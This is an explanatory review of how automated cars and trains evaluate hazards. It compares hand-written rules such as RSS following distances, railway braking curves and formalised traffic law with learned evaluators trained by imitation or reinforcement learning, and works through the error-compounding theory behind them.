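# Learned Hazard Evaluation and Hand-Written Rules in Automated Driving and Rail

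## What hazard evaluation is and where learning enters it

Automated cars and trains use sensors and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. Part of that work is hazard evaluation, which means judging whether a situation is likely to lead to harm and how urgently to respond. Engineers can write this judgement as rules, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead. They can also train a model to make the judgement, using recordings of human driving or practice in a simulator. Many vehicles combine the two methods, and it is an open question how far the trained model can replace the written rules where a mistake can kill someone.

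When a train approaches a station platform, a camera and an image classifier can establish that a person is standing there, and roughly where. The danger depends on whether that person will be on the track before the train has passed. *Beyond object identification* (Müller and Schmidt, 2024) uses a scene of this kind to argue that research on railway AI has concentrated on the smaller problem of identifying and locating objects. A more accurate classifier does not separate a waiting passenger from the rare person who will enter the track, by accident or on purpose, because both belong to the same object class. Trains would hardly run if they braked for everyone near the edge. The 33 train drivers interviewed for the paper rated a picture of people waiting behind the safety line at 1.9 on a ten-point scale of danger and a picture of someone walking between the rails at 7.9, though a detector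 would report "person" for both.

### Hazard, risk and situation awareness

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), the European Commission's law on assessing changes to railways, defines a hazard as "a condition that could lead to an accident". It defines risk as a combination of how often accidents and incidents cause harm and how severe that harm is. On these definitions, the person on the platform is already a hazard, though usually a slight one, and hazard evaluation means grading that hazard from moment to moment. In the regulation, the similar term "risk evaluation" means a procedure for determining whether a system has reached an acceptable level of risk. People do this at a desk, whereas hazard evaluation happens in the vehicle, in seconds. Usage varies, however, and Müller and Schmidt use "risk evaluation" for what a driver does in the cab.

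Psychologists' standard account of what the driver does there is situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley set out in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives its three levels as perceiving the elements of a scene, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their likely future. On the platform, the driver perceives a person two metres from the edge, facing the track. Comprehending means judging whether this is a commuter waiting or somebody confused or drunk. Projecting means estimating where the person will be in twenty seconds. Some engineers distinguish detection (something is there), recognition (it is a human) and identification (it is a worker in a safety vest), all of which belong to perceiving. Engineers call comprehension and projection together scene understanding. Hazard evaluation adds a judgment of how bad the danger is, how soon it will come, and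 what to do about it.

Projection can reverse a hazard judgement. Müller and Schmidt relay an example from earlier interviews with train drivers. A vehicle standing on a level crossing may worry a driver less than one farther away that is approaching at speed, because the first will be gone when the train arrives and the second may be on the crossing. A rule based only on distance from the rails would rank the two in the wrong order.

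### The processing chain and its learned parts

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design for an automated vehicle, which divides the work among modules that run in sequence. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and other instruments, and a localisation step places the vehicle on a map. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with positions and velocities. Prediction forecasts how each object will move over the next several seconds. The planning module, or planner, chooses a path and a speed. Control converts the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. On a train, the rails fix the path, so the planner chooses only the speed.

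Engineers can put a learned part at several points in this chain, and its position determines whether it judges hazards at all.

A system can use learned perception without learning to evaluate hazards. In *RailSafeNet* (2026), a warning system for trams, only the perception is learned. Neural networks find the rails and nearby objects in video from a single camera. A rule-based component, written by hand, then classifies the risk from each object by comparing its projected distance with the standard rail gauge of 1,435 millimetres. The German project safe.trAIn (2025) set its perception system similar goals, which were to detect people on the tracks and obstacles heavy enough that hitting them could injure passengers. Someone already on the track needs little further evaluation, but these goals do not cover people still on the platform, who need much more.

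With learned prediction, the hazard judgement can be split between a model and a written rule. Suppose a model forecasts a one in five hundred probability that the person on the platform will step off the edge. This forecast is Endsley's third level, and it is most of what a driver would want to know. Someone still has to decide what probability justifies emergency braking, and engineers can write that threshold as a rule. Either the forecast or the threshold can be wrong even if the other is right.

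A learned planner is a learned evaluator in the full sense, meaning a trained model whose output expresses how dangerous a situation is. To choose a path, it has to rank the options, and the ranking reflects danger as well as comfort and progress. Some planners expose this ranking. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, survey planners with interpretable cost maps, which show engineers the penalty the model assigns to each place the vehicle might go. Other planners output only the chosen path, so an observer has to infer the evaluation of danger from that path.

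An end-to-end model replaces separate modules with one network that maps sensor data to a driving path or directly to control commands. Engineers train the whole network together to reduce the error in that output. Early versions, in 2004 and 2016, learned to steer from camera images in fairly simple settings. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. Such a model must evaluate hazards in some way to slow for one pedestrian and pass another, but it may have no part that produces a danger rating engineers could read and test separately. Wang and colleagues identify this lack of transparency as the problem that safety work on end-to-end systems tries to address, whereas for modular systems they stress errors that spread from one module to the next. They also cover newer vision-language-action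 models, which use a model trained on images and text to help with unusual scenes.

### How the models learn

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what recorded human drivers did. A fleet of vehicles logs video together with each driver's steering and acceleration, and training adjusts the model until it predicts those actions from the video. The model is given no explicit definition of danger, so it learns caution only as far as the recorded drivers showed it. This works well in ordinary traffic but less well in rare emergencies, because the recordings contain few of them and, as Nebot and Berrio Perez point out, people respond to them inconsistently.

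Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward that people have specified. Training makes the actions that raise the reward more likely. Nebot and Berrio Perez list behaviours to reward, including avoiding collisions, yielding correctly, obeying the law and needing few human interventions. A simulator can generate far more sudden cut-ins and odd pedestrian behaviour than test drivers could safely stage. Developers of end-to-end systems commonly use imitation to train a competent driver, then reinforcement learning to improve it in rare situations. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that this second stage could make a model safer than human drivers, though they concede that reward design, simulator realism and computing costs limit the gain.

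### Where the system operates, and who is watching

Every such system has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions its engineers designed it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for traffic jams on freeways and a feature for one neighbourhood in good weather. The ODD limits which hazards the system has to be able to judge. Even a vehicle whose driving is entirely learned has this written limit.

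For road vehicles, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes how the human and the system divide the driving at each level. At Level 2, the system helps with both steering and speed while the human drives and monitors. At Level 3, the system drives and the human must take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Tesla's supervised system can do nearly all of the driving, but the person behind the wheel is responsible for catching its mistakes.

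The SAE levels describe the roles of the driver and the system without specifying how the system judges hazards, so a Level 4 car may use rules, learning or both. Automatic emergency braking is a very direct form of hazard evaluation, because the system must decide whether a collision is close enough to justify braking. SAE International still leaves it out of the scale because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

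*FRSign* (Harb, Rébéna and colleagues, 2020), a paper on training systems to recognise railway signals, sets out the grades of automation (GoA) that railways use. At GoA1 a driver runs the train. At GoA2 the system starts and stops it, but a driver stays in the cab, watches the track and deals with emergencies. GoA3 keeps only an attendant on board, and GoA4 has no staff on the train at all. For hazard evaluation the large step is from GoA2 to GoA3, because there is no longer a driver in the cab watching the track.

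### How road and rail differ

A train cannot swerve, so a driver or system that judges a situation dangerous can only brake, more or less hard, and sound the horn. A car can also change lanes or steer around an obstacle. Each of those moves may create a new hazard, so a road planner has many more possible outcomes to compare.

The train's decision is simpler but has to come much earlier. Harb and colleagues give the stopping distance of a ten-car passenger train from 100 km/h as about 500 metres. A train at that speed covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the decision to brake must come at least 18 seconds before the train would otherwise reach a person. A car braking hard from the same speed on a dry road needs about 50 metres, which it would cover in under two seconds at that speed. A car can therefore often wait until a pedestrian moves towards the road, while a train usually has to act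 on a guess about what somebody is going to do.

Railway signalling already handles one large class of hazard, collisions between trains, so the driver does not have to judge it. The line consists of block sections, each protected by a signal. A yellow signal means that the next one is red, and engineers set the block lengths so that any train obeying the signals can stop in time. Other systems send the train a movement authority, which is permission to run up to a stated point. In both cases hand-written rules keep trains apart, so a learned evaluator does not need to. Its remaining task is to evaluate hazards that signalling mostly does not detect, such as people, animals, fallen trees and rocks.

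Some railways have removed most of those as well. Metros with fenced or tunnelled track, often with platform screen doors, run at GoA4 today, largely by keeping hazards out rather than judging them. This is why Harb and colleagues call train automation solved in closed environments but a serious challenge on the open main line. Nearly all roads are open in this sense.

A final advantage of rail is that a train can fall back on slowing or stopping when a subsystem cannot assess the situation. This mainly causes delays, whereas a car that stops in a live lane may cause an accident.

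### What "replacing" written rules can mean

People who ask whether learning can replace written rules may have any of three things in mind.

If they mean the rules on board, replacement requires that no hand-written hazard rule acts while the vehicle is moving. A car with a learned planner and a runtime checker (a separate component that can veto or replace the planner's action) does not meet this requirement, even if the checker rarely steps in.

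They may mean the rules in the training reward. An engineer who writes a penalty for collisions or for running a red light has still written a rule, but a weaker one than a rule on board the vehicle. The on-board rule applies every time the software finds its condition met, whereas the training penalty only makes the behaviour less likely, and the model may learn to trade it off against speed or comfort. Pure imitation learning has no such reward, although somebody still has to choose which recordings count as good driving.

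Or they may mean the rules in the safety argument, which sets out why an authority should accept the system. European rail law recognises a "code of practice", a written set of rules that controls particular hazards when applied correctly. It also defines a "reference system", one that has proved acceptably safe in use and can serve as a comparison for a new system. On the road, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving in June 2026. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft regulation as organised around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must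 demonstrate compliance with traffic rules. A learned evaluator could in principle meet the first requirement on results alone, but the second means the safety argument must address written rules, whatever software the car runs.

The question is whether, within a stated ODD, a learned evaluator's output can determine how a vehicle responds to hazards, with no written rule able to overrule it, and whether anyone can show before deployment that the remaining risk is acceptable. Tesla's version 12 largely removes the onboard rules, but it relies on a human supervisor in place of a checker. The reinforcement learning that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe still has written objectives in its reward, and the UN regulation includes traffic law in the safety argument.

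## Hazard rules written by hand: how they work and where they run out

A hand-written hazard rule must use quantities a vehicle can measure, mostly positions and speeds. The simplest rules use time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) describes it as the time two vehicles would take to collide if both kept their present speed and path. For one car following another, it equals the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car doing 20 m/s that is 30 metres behind a car doing 10 m/s has a time to collision of three seconds. Engineers turn the measure into a rule by adding a threshold and a response, such as full braking below 1.5 seconds.

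Time to collision is weak because it assumes constant speed. If one car follows five metres behind another and both travel at 20 m/s, they will never collide on that assumption, even though the gap is dangerously short at that speed. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) accordingly defines time to collision as infinite whenever the predicted paths do not meet. The same review points out that the number means little until it is compared with what the vehicle can do. A train at 100 km/h, for example, cannot stop in three seconds, though that may be plenty of time for a car.

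### A safe following distance with a proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) drops the assumption of constant speed and considers what happens if the car in front brakes hard. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), was developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the "duty of care", the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

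A rear car travels at speed v_r behind a front car travelling at speed v_f. The front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops.

During the response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ at its original speed, plus ½·a·ρ² because it is accelerating. Its speed has by then risen to v_r + ρ·a. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2·b) to stop, so the rear car's braking adds (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min). The front car also moves forward while it brakes, by v_f²/(2·b_max), and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. Subtracting it gives the minimum safe distance:

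d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both stop. This argument requires b_max to be larger than b_min.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a possible acceleration of 3 m/s² and a b_max of 8 m/s². The table gives each term in metres for two values of b_min.

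| Term | b_min = 4 m/s² | b_min = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Response time at original speed | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Acceleration during response time | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rear car's braking | 57.8 | 38.5 |
| Front car's braking (subtracted) | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Safe distance d | 43.2 | 23.9 |

Under a German rule of thumb, drivers keep a following distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 36 metres at 72 km/h. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) mention it in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* as one of the standard formulas that researchers have used to make the law's "sufficient distance" precise.

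RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap falls below d. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time, then must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this procedure never hits the car ahead. The drive begins at a safe moment, and no collision can occur between one safe moment and the next. When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest.

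That simplicity depends on the exact wording of the rules. If RSS also required a front car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. The model aims only to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident. The theorem does not guarantee that the car will avoid every crash, because a car surrounded on a motorway cannot stop other cars from driving into it.

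### Who chooses the numbers

Raising b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² cut the safe distance by almost half. The proof holds for both values, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. The rear car also cannot determine how hard the front car can brake, and if the front car brakes harder than b_max, the guarantee no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, possibly with different values for robotic and human drivers and for wet or icy roads.

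Somebody has to choose the assumptions a safety model makes about other road users. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions for a set of traffic scenarios. They cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) adapts four of the scenarios. Car following requires only one assumption, how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, while a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk requires nine, including limits on speed, acceleration and how quickly the person can change direction.

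Certad and colleagues then took values from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the leader's hardest braking was about 2 m/s², a quarter of the value in the worked example. Using 2 m/s² in that example would reduce the RSS safe distance to zero and violate the proof's condition that b_max exceed b_min. The video evidently contained no emergency stops. Observed behaviour is therefore a poor source of worst-case values unless the recordings are long enough to include emergencies.

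According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), regulators or manufacturers still have to refine the assumptions in IEEE 2846, including how they should vary with the operational design domain. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) states that the standard has no procedure for checking conformity, does not prescribe how the automated car should behave, and cannot guarantee that two conforming cars are safe with each other. The IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, lists perception and prediction errors as out of scope. The group has since published a guide, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to find and validate values for the assumptions.

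### Traffic law in temporal logic

Checking whether a car keeps its distance means comparing two numbers at one instant. Much of traffic law, however, concerns the order of events. In overtaking, for example, a car is first behind another, then beside it, then in front. Temporal logic can express this order by adding operators such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually" to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

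Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated part of the German road code for dual carriageways into this form. Each rule reads "always, if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds". The code forbids a driver to speed up while somebody is overtaking. In logic this becomes:

always ( right of the other vehicle and near it → not accelerating )

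Here, "near" means closer than three metres, and "accelerating" means accelerating at more than 0.5 m/s². The ban on overtaking on the right needs a longer premise that includes its exceptions. It applies unless the car is in an acceleration lane, in a lane that diverges from the main carriageway, in dense traffic, or in a built-up area on a road other than a motorway. A monitoring program can then test each rule at every time step.

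Giving numbers to the law's words is harder. Drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, for example. A German court had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they found no other. They defined dense traffic as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. They also found a fault in the law. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn, and the code does not establish which rule takes priority.

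The researchers also checked recorded traffic against the finished rules. At a merging site in Germany, drivers kept less than the formal safe distance about 8 per cent of the time, and at a Chinese site about 4 per cent. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. The recordings can't show whether people often break the law or the formal version is stricter than the law as police and courts apply it.

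Such formulas can also constrain a learned planner. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system that checks driving actions proposed by a large language model against formal traffic rules, including the German law on safe distance. The check is formal because a model that reads the rules in its prompt may interpret them ambiguously.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Suppose a van has stopped in a lane bounded by a solid line. If the car behind obeys the rule against crossing the line, it may be stuck until the van moves. Engineers can solve this by writing an exception. Manas and colleagues describe a framework by Manas and Paschke in which a base rule forbids crossing the line and an added layer permits crossing it with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. However, engineers have to foresee each exception, and the list of exceptions keeps growing.

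Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, ranked the rules instead. They developed the method for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy a collision transfers to their bodies, so that braking still lowers the score when the car can no longer avoid the collision. When the ranking is complete, the planner compares two outcomes on the highest rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

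Suppose the rules that apply to the stopped van are ranked with "do not stay blocked" first, "stay in the lane" second and "keep clear of obstacles" third. The car squeezes past inside its lane if there is room. If the second and third rules change places, it crosses the line to give the van more space. When the van fills the lane, the car crosses the line under either ranking, because "do not stay blocked" comes first in both. Censi and colleagues obtained the first two behaviours from nuTonomy's planner by changing only the order of the second and third rules.

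Another of their experiments shows that the ranking of collisions can determine which crash the planner chooses. The planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions were ranked equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions that were the car's own fault were ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed into the vehicle coming the wrong way, because that collision would not be its fault.

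Engineers have no special authority to make that choice, and Censi and colleagues want public regulation to settle the rankings that affect safety and liability. An engineer's intuition may also conflict with the law. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues report in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that German law at the time did not let a driver exceed the speed limit even to save a life, on the grounds that saving one person does not justify endangering another. A rulebook that ranks "protect human life" above every traffic law could allow the driver to speed in that case.

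### Braking curves on the railway

The railway's counterpart to the safe following distance keeps a train from passing a fixed point, the end of its movement authority. In the European Train Control System, the continent's common signalling system, trackside equipment sends the authority to a computer on the train, which works backwards from the end point to find the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time. If the train can brake at a rate b and has a distance d left, that speed is the square root of 2·b·d. Plotted against distance, these speeds form a braking curve.

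Harb and colleagues give a stopping distance of 500 metres from 100 km/h, which corresponds to a braking rate of about 0.77 m/s². At that rate, a train 250 metres from the end of its authority may travel at no more than 71 km/h, and at 125 metres no more than 50 km/h. Real braking curves also allow for gradients, for the delay before the brakes take hold and for errors in the train's estimate of its own position. The driver gets a warning as the train approaches the limit. If the train exceeds the final curve, the computer applies the emergency brake, whatever the driver does.

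This calculation has no equivalent of the b_max in RSS. Signalling traditionally assumes that the train ahead could stop instantly, which in the road formula means setting b_max to infinity. For the two cars at 72 km/h, with b_min at 4 m/s², that would raise the safe distance from 43 to 68 metres. Railways can accommodate the longer gaps because one organisation controls all the movements on a line and plans the gaps into the timetable.

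People still have to choose the numbers behind the braking curve, since wet leaves on the rails can cut braking below the rate the curve assumes. The curve also only keeps the train from passing the end of its movement authority. If somebody steps off a platform 200 metres ahead, the authority does not get shorter and the computer lets the train continue.

### Words and situations without a rule

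A braking curve works because "do not pass this point" leaves nothing to interpret, whereas "drive with due care" is almost entirely open to interpretation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of care depends on social norms, changes over time and becomes clearer only as courts rule on past accidents. RSS replaces this standard with a fixed set of assumptions, which makes it computable, but a court may not regard satisfying those assumptions as sufficient care. Hand-written rules also have to anticipate each hazard. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down because a child may follow. Engineers can write a rule for balls, but they also have to think of other cases, such as an escaped dog.

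German law also forbids driving so slowly "without good reason" that one impedes traffic. A threshold on the difference in speed can stand in for "impede", but no comparable measure exists for "good reason", which covers whatever a sensible person would accept. Some researchers take their thresholds from human behaviour. Manas and colleagues describe how Yu and others examined hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with neighbouring vehicles. The resulting rule is written by hand but its threshold comes from data, so writing rules and learning them overlap somewhat.

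Other gaps arise because nobody thought of the situation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the usual practice in the car industry, which is to list the hazards, assess each one and reduce its risk to a reasonable level. The paper collects incidents that fit badly into such lists. One robotaxi drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Another dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is another example, because its software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

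These cases show that the developers had not accounted for every situation on the road. They do not show that the written rules were at fault, because robotaxis combine learned and written parts. Under the international standard ISO 21448, such a gap is an "insufficiency of specification", and developers should search for the missing situations by repeated testing. Koopman and Widen observe that this approach still assumes developers can find enough of them before deployment.

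Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software, which drove in a limited area. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Writing 200 rules is manageable, but checking how they combine is harder. Manas and colleagues find that most research covers only a subset of traffic law, such as motorway driving, and that checking the interactions among many obscure rules quickly exceeds what formal tools can compute.

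### Caution that blocks the road

Engineers can cover unknown situations by making a rule more cautious, but the road then carries fewer cars. The safe-distance formula gives a rough idea of how many fewer. Suppose every car in a lane is five metres long, travels at 20 m/s and keeps exactly the required gap. The lane then carries about 2,500 cars an hour with b_min at 6 m/s² and about 1,500 with b_min at 4 m/s². If the rule also allows for the car ahead stopping instantly, the figure falls below 1,000. Real traffic is less orderly, but longer gaps would still reduce capacity, and other drivers would cut into them.

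Cautious rules can keep a car from making progress. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a reading of the duty of care that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because the car would block traffic. Manas and colleagues note that a car that never edges forward at a four-way stop may wait indefinitely, because human drivers expect some assertiveness before they yield. However, edging forward too early can be an offence. In a similar conflict between law and custom, one manufacturer followed custom and programmed its cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen cite the safety recall that followed.

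Stopping can also do harm directly. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Often the vehicle had stopped because it could not handle the situation safely. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured someone, but a car stopped in front of a fire engine shifts risk from the people around the car to whoever is waiting for help.

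### Categories that nobody can fully define

Any rule about pedestrians needs a way to decide what counts as a pedestrian. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) studied the main safety standard for vehicle electronics. The standard assumes that engineers can specify what each component should do and then check the component against that specification. They argue that some perception tasks may be "inherently unspecifiable". People learn categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, and rules capture these categories only in part.

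*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows why hand-written rules cannot completely define a pedestrian. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head in the right places is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this sufficient condition leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a person whose head is hidden behind a sign. Being under eight feet tall is a necessary condition, but dustbins meet it too. Adding detail does not close the gap between the two conditions, because "leg" and "torso" have no complete definition either. A program that receives only pixels has the same problem, because its rules must define legs and torsos in terms of pixels.

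When engineers cannot specify a requirement such as "detect pedestrians", Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing it with a stricter one that they can specify. "Detect all obstacles within ten metres" covers every pedestrian in that range, and radar, lidar and conventional signal processing can meet this requirement without a trained model. This is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things. Salay and Czarnecki concede that it fails when a car must hit one of two obstacles and needs to know which is a person.

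It also fails at the much more ordinary task of prediction. A pedestrian, unlike a bollard, may turn without warning, but a planner whose only category is "obstacle" has to treat both alike. On a station platform, the category that matters is "somebody about to step onto the track", which is at least as hard to define as "pedestrian".

This argument gives a strong reason to use learning for recognising objects, but it does not show that the vehicle must also learn how to respond. Once a classifier has supplied an object's position and speed, engineers can specify the safe distance completely, and Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring developers to write a program wherever a complete specification is possible. Scene understanding, which comes between recognition and response, involves people's intentions, and no complete specification of it is in sight. A written rule also depends on accurate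 perception, because if the classifier misses a pedestrian, the formula will be applied to the wrong object, even if it calculates that distance correctly.

### Inspecting and correcting a rule

Defenders of written rules can reply that a rule's faults are at least visible. IEEE lists transparency and the possibility of formal verification as the advantages of formal safety models. For example, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how researchers used a theorem prover to show that RSS prevents collisions along the lane, then turned the model into executable code in a way that preserved the proof. When an unproven version caused a collision in simulation, they could trace it back to the formal model and find the faulty assumption.

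Less rigorous methods help too. Esterle and colleagues found mistakes in their own definitions by replaying recorded traffic, since a rule that nearly every driver seems to break has probably been mistranslated. After an accident, a rule-based system can record which rule it broke and which higher-priority rule it was obeying, and Manas and colleagues expect such records to matter in court. In the case of the recall over rolling stops, developers had deliberately programmed the behaviour, with a stated maximum speed, so they had a specific instruction to remove.

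The argument that hand-written rules can be inspected is strongest for a few rules with clear inputs, such as a following distance or a braking curve, and weakens as the number of rules grows. Inspection can reveal errors in the rules engineers wrote, but rereading them would not have revealed that wet concrete was missing from the list. Independent checking also requires rules that software can read, and Fisher and colleagues judged in 2020 that existing written standards could not yet be converted into that form.

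Correcting a rulebook can introduce new problems. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the very bottom preserves every earlier preference between outcomes, but they warn that adding one anywhere else may overturn some of those preferences. A rule written in response to a fatal crash will normally belong near the top, so engineers who add it have to retest the car in situations it used to handle well.

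## How a system learns to judge hazards, and what the training signal misses

A learned evaluator's judgment of danger comes from a training signal, a number that engineers train the model to raise or lower. They can supply this signal in four main ways: by having the model copy drivers' actions, giving it labels for dangerous situations, inferring from driving records what drivers try to avoid, or writing a reward and letting the model practise. Most of these methods still use hand-written rules, but during training rather than on board the vehicle.

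### Copying drivers, and the price of ignoring a rare hazard

Imitation is still the dominant method for end-to-end driving, according to *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026). The data are pairs of a recorded scene s and the driver's action a. If π(s) is the action the model picks in scene s, training adjusts the model to reduce its average error over N scenes:

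L = (1/N) · Σ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

This version suits predictions of a single number, such as braking in m/s². Others measure the error by, for example, how little probability the model gave to the driver's action. In every version, the model learns what counts as dangerous from what drivers do, and the loss contains no written hazard rule.

Because the loss is an average, rare scenes hardly affect it. Suppose a hazard appears in one scene in a million, and the driver brakes for it at 8 m/s². Everywhere else the model's braking is off by about 0.1 m/s², a squared error of 0.01. If the model handles the hazard just as accurately, its average loss is 0.01. If it does not brake at all, its squared error in that scene is 64, which adds 0.000064 to the average, an increase of 0.6 per cent. Cutting the model's typical error in ordinary scenes from 0.1 to 0.0997 m/s², a change no passenger would notice,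 would offset that increase.

At five scenes a second, a million scenes is about 56 hours of driving, so a fleet of a thousand cars would meet this hazard about 18 times an hour. A large network may learn the rare response anyway, but the average loss is a poor guide to whether it has. Engineers could count the hazard scene 10,000 times, which would raise its share of the loss to roughly 0.6, far more than all the other scenes together. But they would need a way to decide which scenes are hazards.

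Careful drivers worsen the shortage of dangerous examples, because someone who slows before every blind corner leaves no record of what happens to a car that doesn't. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that experts avoid dangerous behaviour, so their records offer little help in recognising it. The recorded drives they used to start training their own model contained no traffic violations.

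### How small mistakes grow

A model that drives also influences what it sees next. If it drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, it gets a view that good drivers' recordings rarely include, and its next mistake becomes more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast such errors can compound. Suppose the model errs with probability ε per decision in the situations the expert meets. A drive has T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Then:

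J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²·ε

The model has T chances to make its first mistake, and after that it may be in unfamiliar situations for up to T more decisions. If ε is one in 10,000 and the model makes five decisions a second, T is 300 for a one-minute drive and the extra cost is up to 9. For a two-minute drive, the limit is 36. These limits are worst cases, but some problems reach them.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers train a model on the expert's recordings, let it drive, and ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reached. They add the answers to the data, retrain and repeat, so the model learns to recover from its own errors. The extra cost then grows only in proportion to T:

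J(model) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε

Here ε measures mistakes in the situations the model itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If u is 5, the extra cost is at most 0.15 for one minute and 0.3 for two, plus a small constant in the full theorem.

The improvement depends on u being small, meaning that the expert can recover from the model's mistakes within a few steps. Braking late for a person on the track violates this assumption, because a train that needs 500 metres to stop will reach a person 300 metres away whoever takes over. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. The method also needs an expert who can answer for every situation and a model capable of learning the answers. A linear bound does not guarantee safety either, since 0.15 a minute is useless if a cost of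 1 stands for a fatal crash.

Newer versions use expert help selectively. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an expert policy takes over during training whenever the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The expert is itself a model trained on human demonstrations and corrections. On unseen scenarios designed to provoke crashes, the resulting driving model had 70 per cent fewer collisions than one trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

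Later theory has revised the T² result in both directions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that plain imitation can achieve linear growth without an interactive expert, provided it is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. The proof also assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the family of models includes the expert's exact behaviour.

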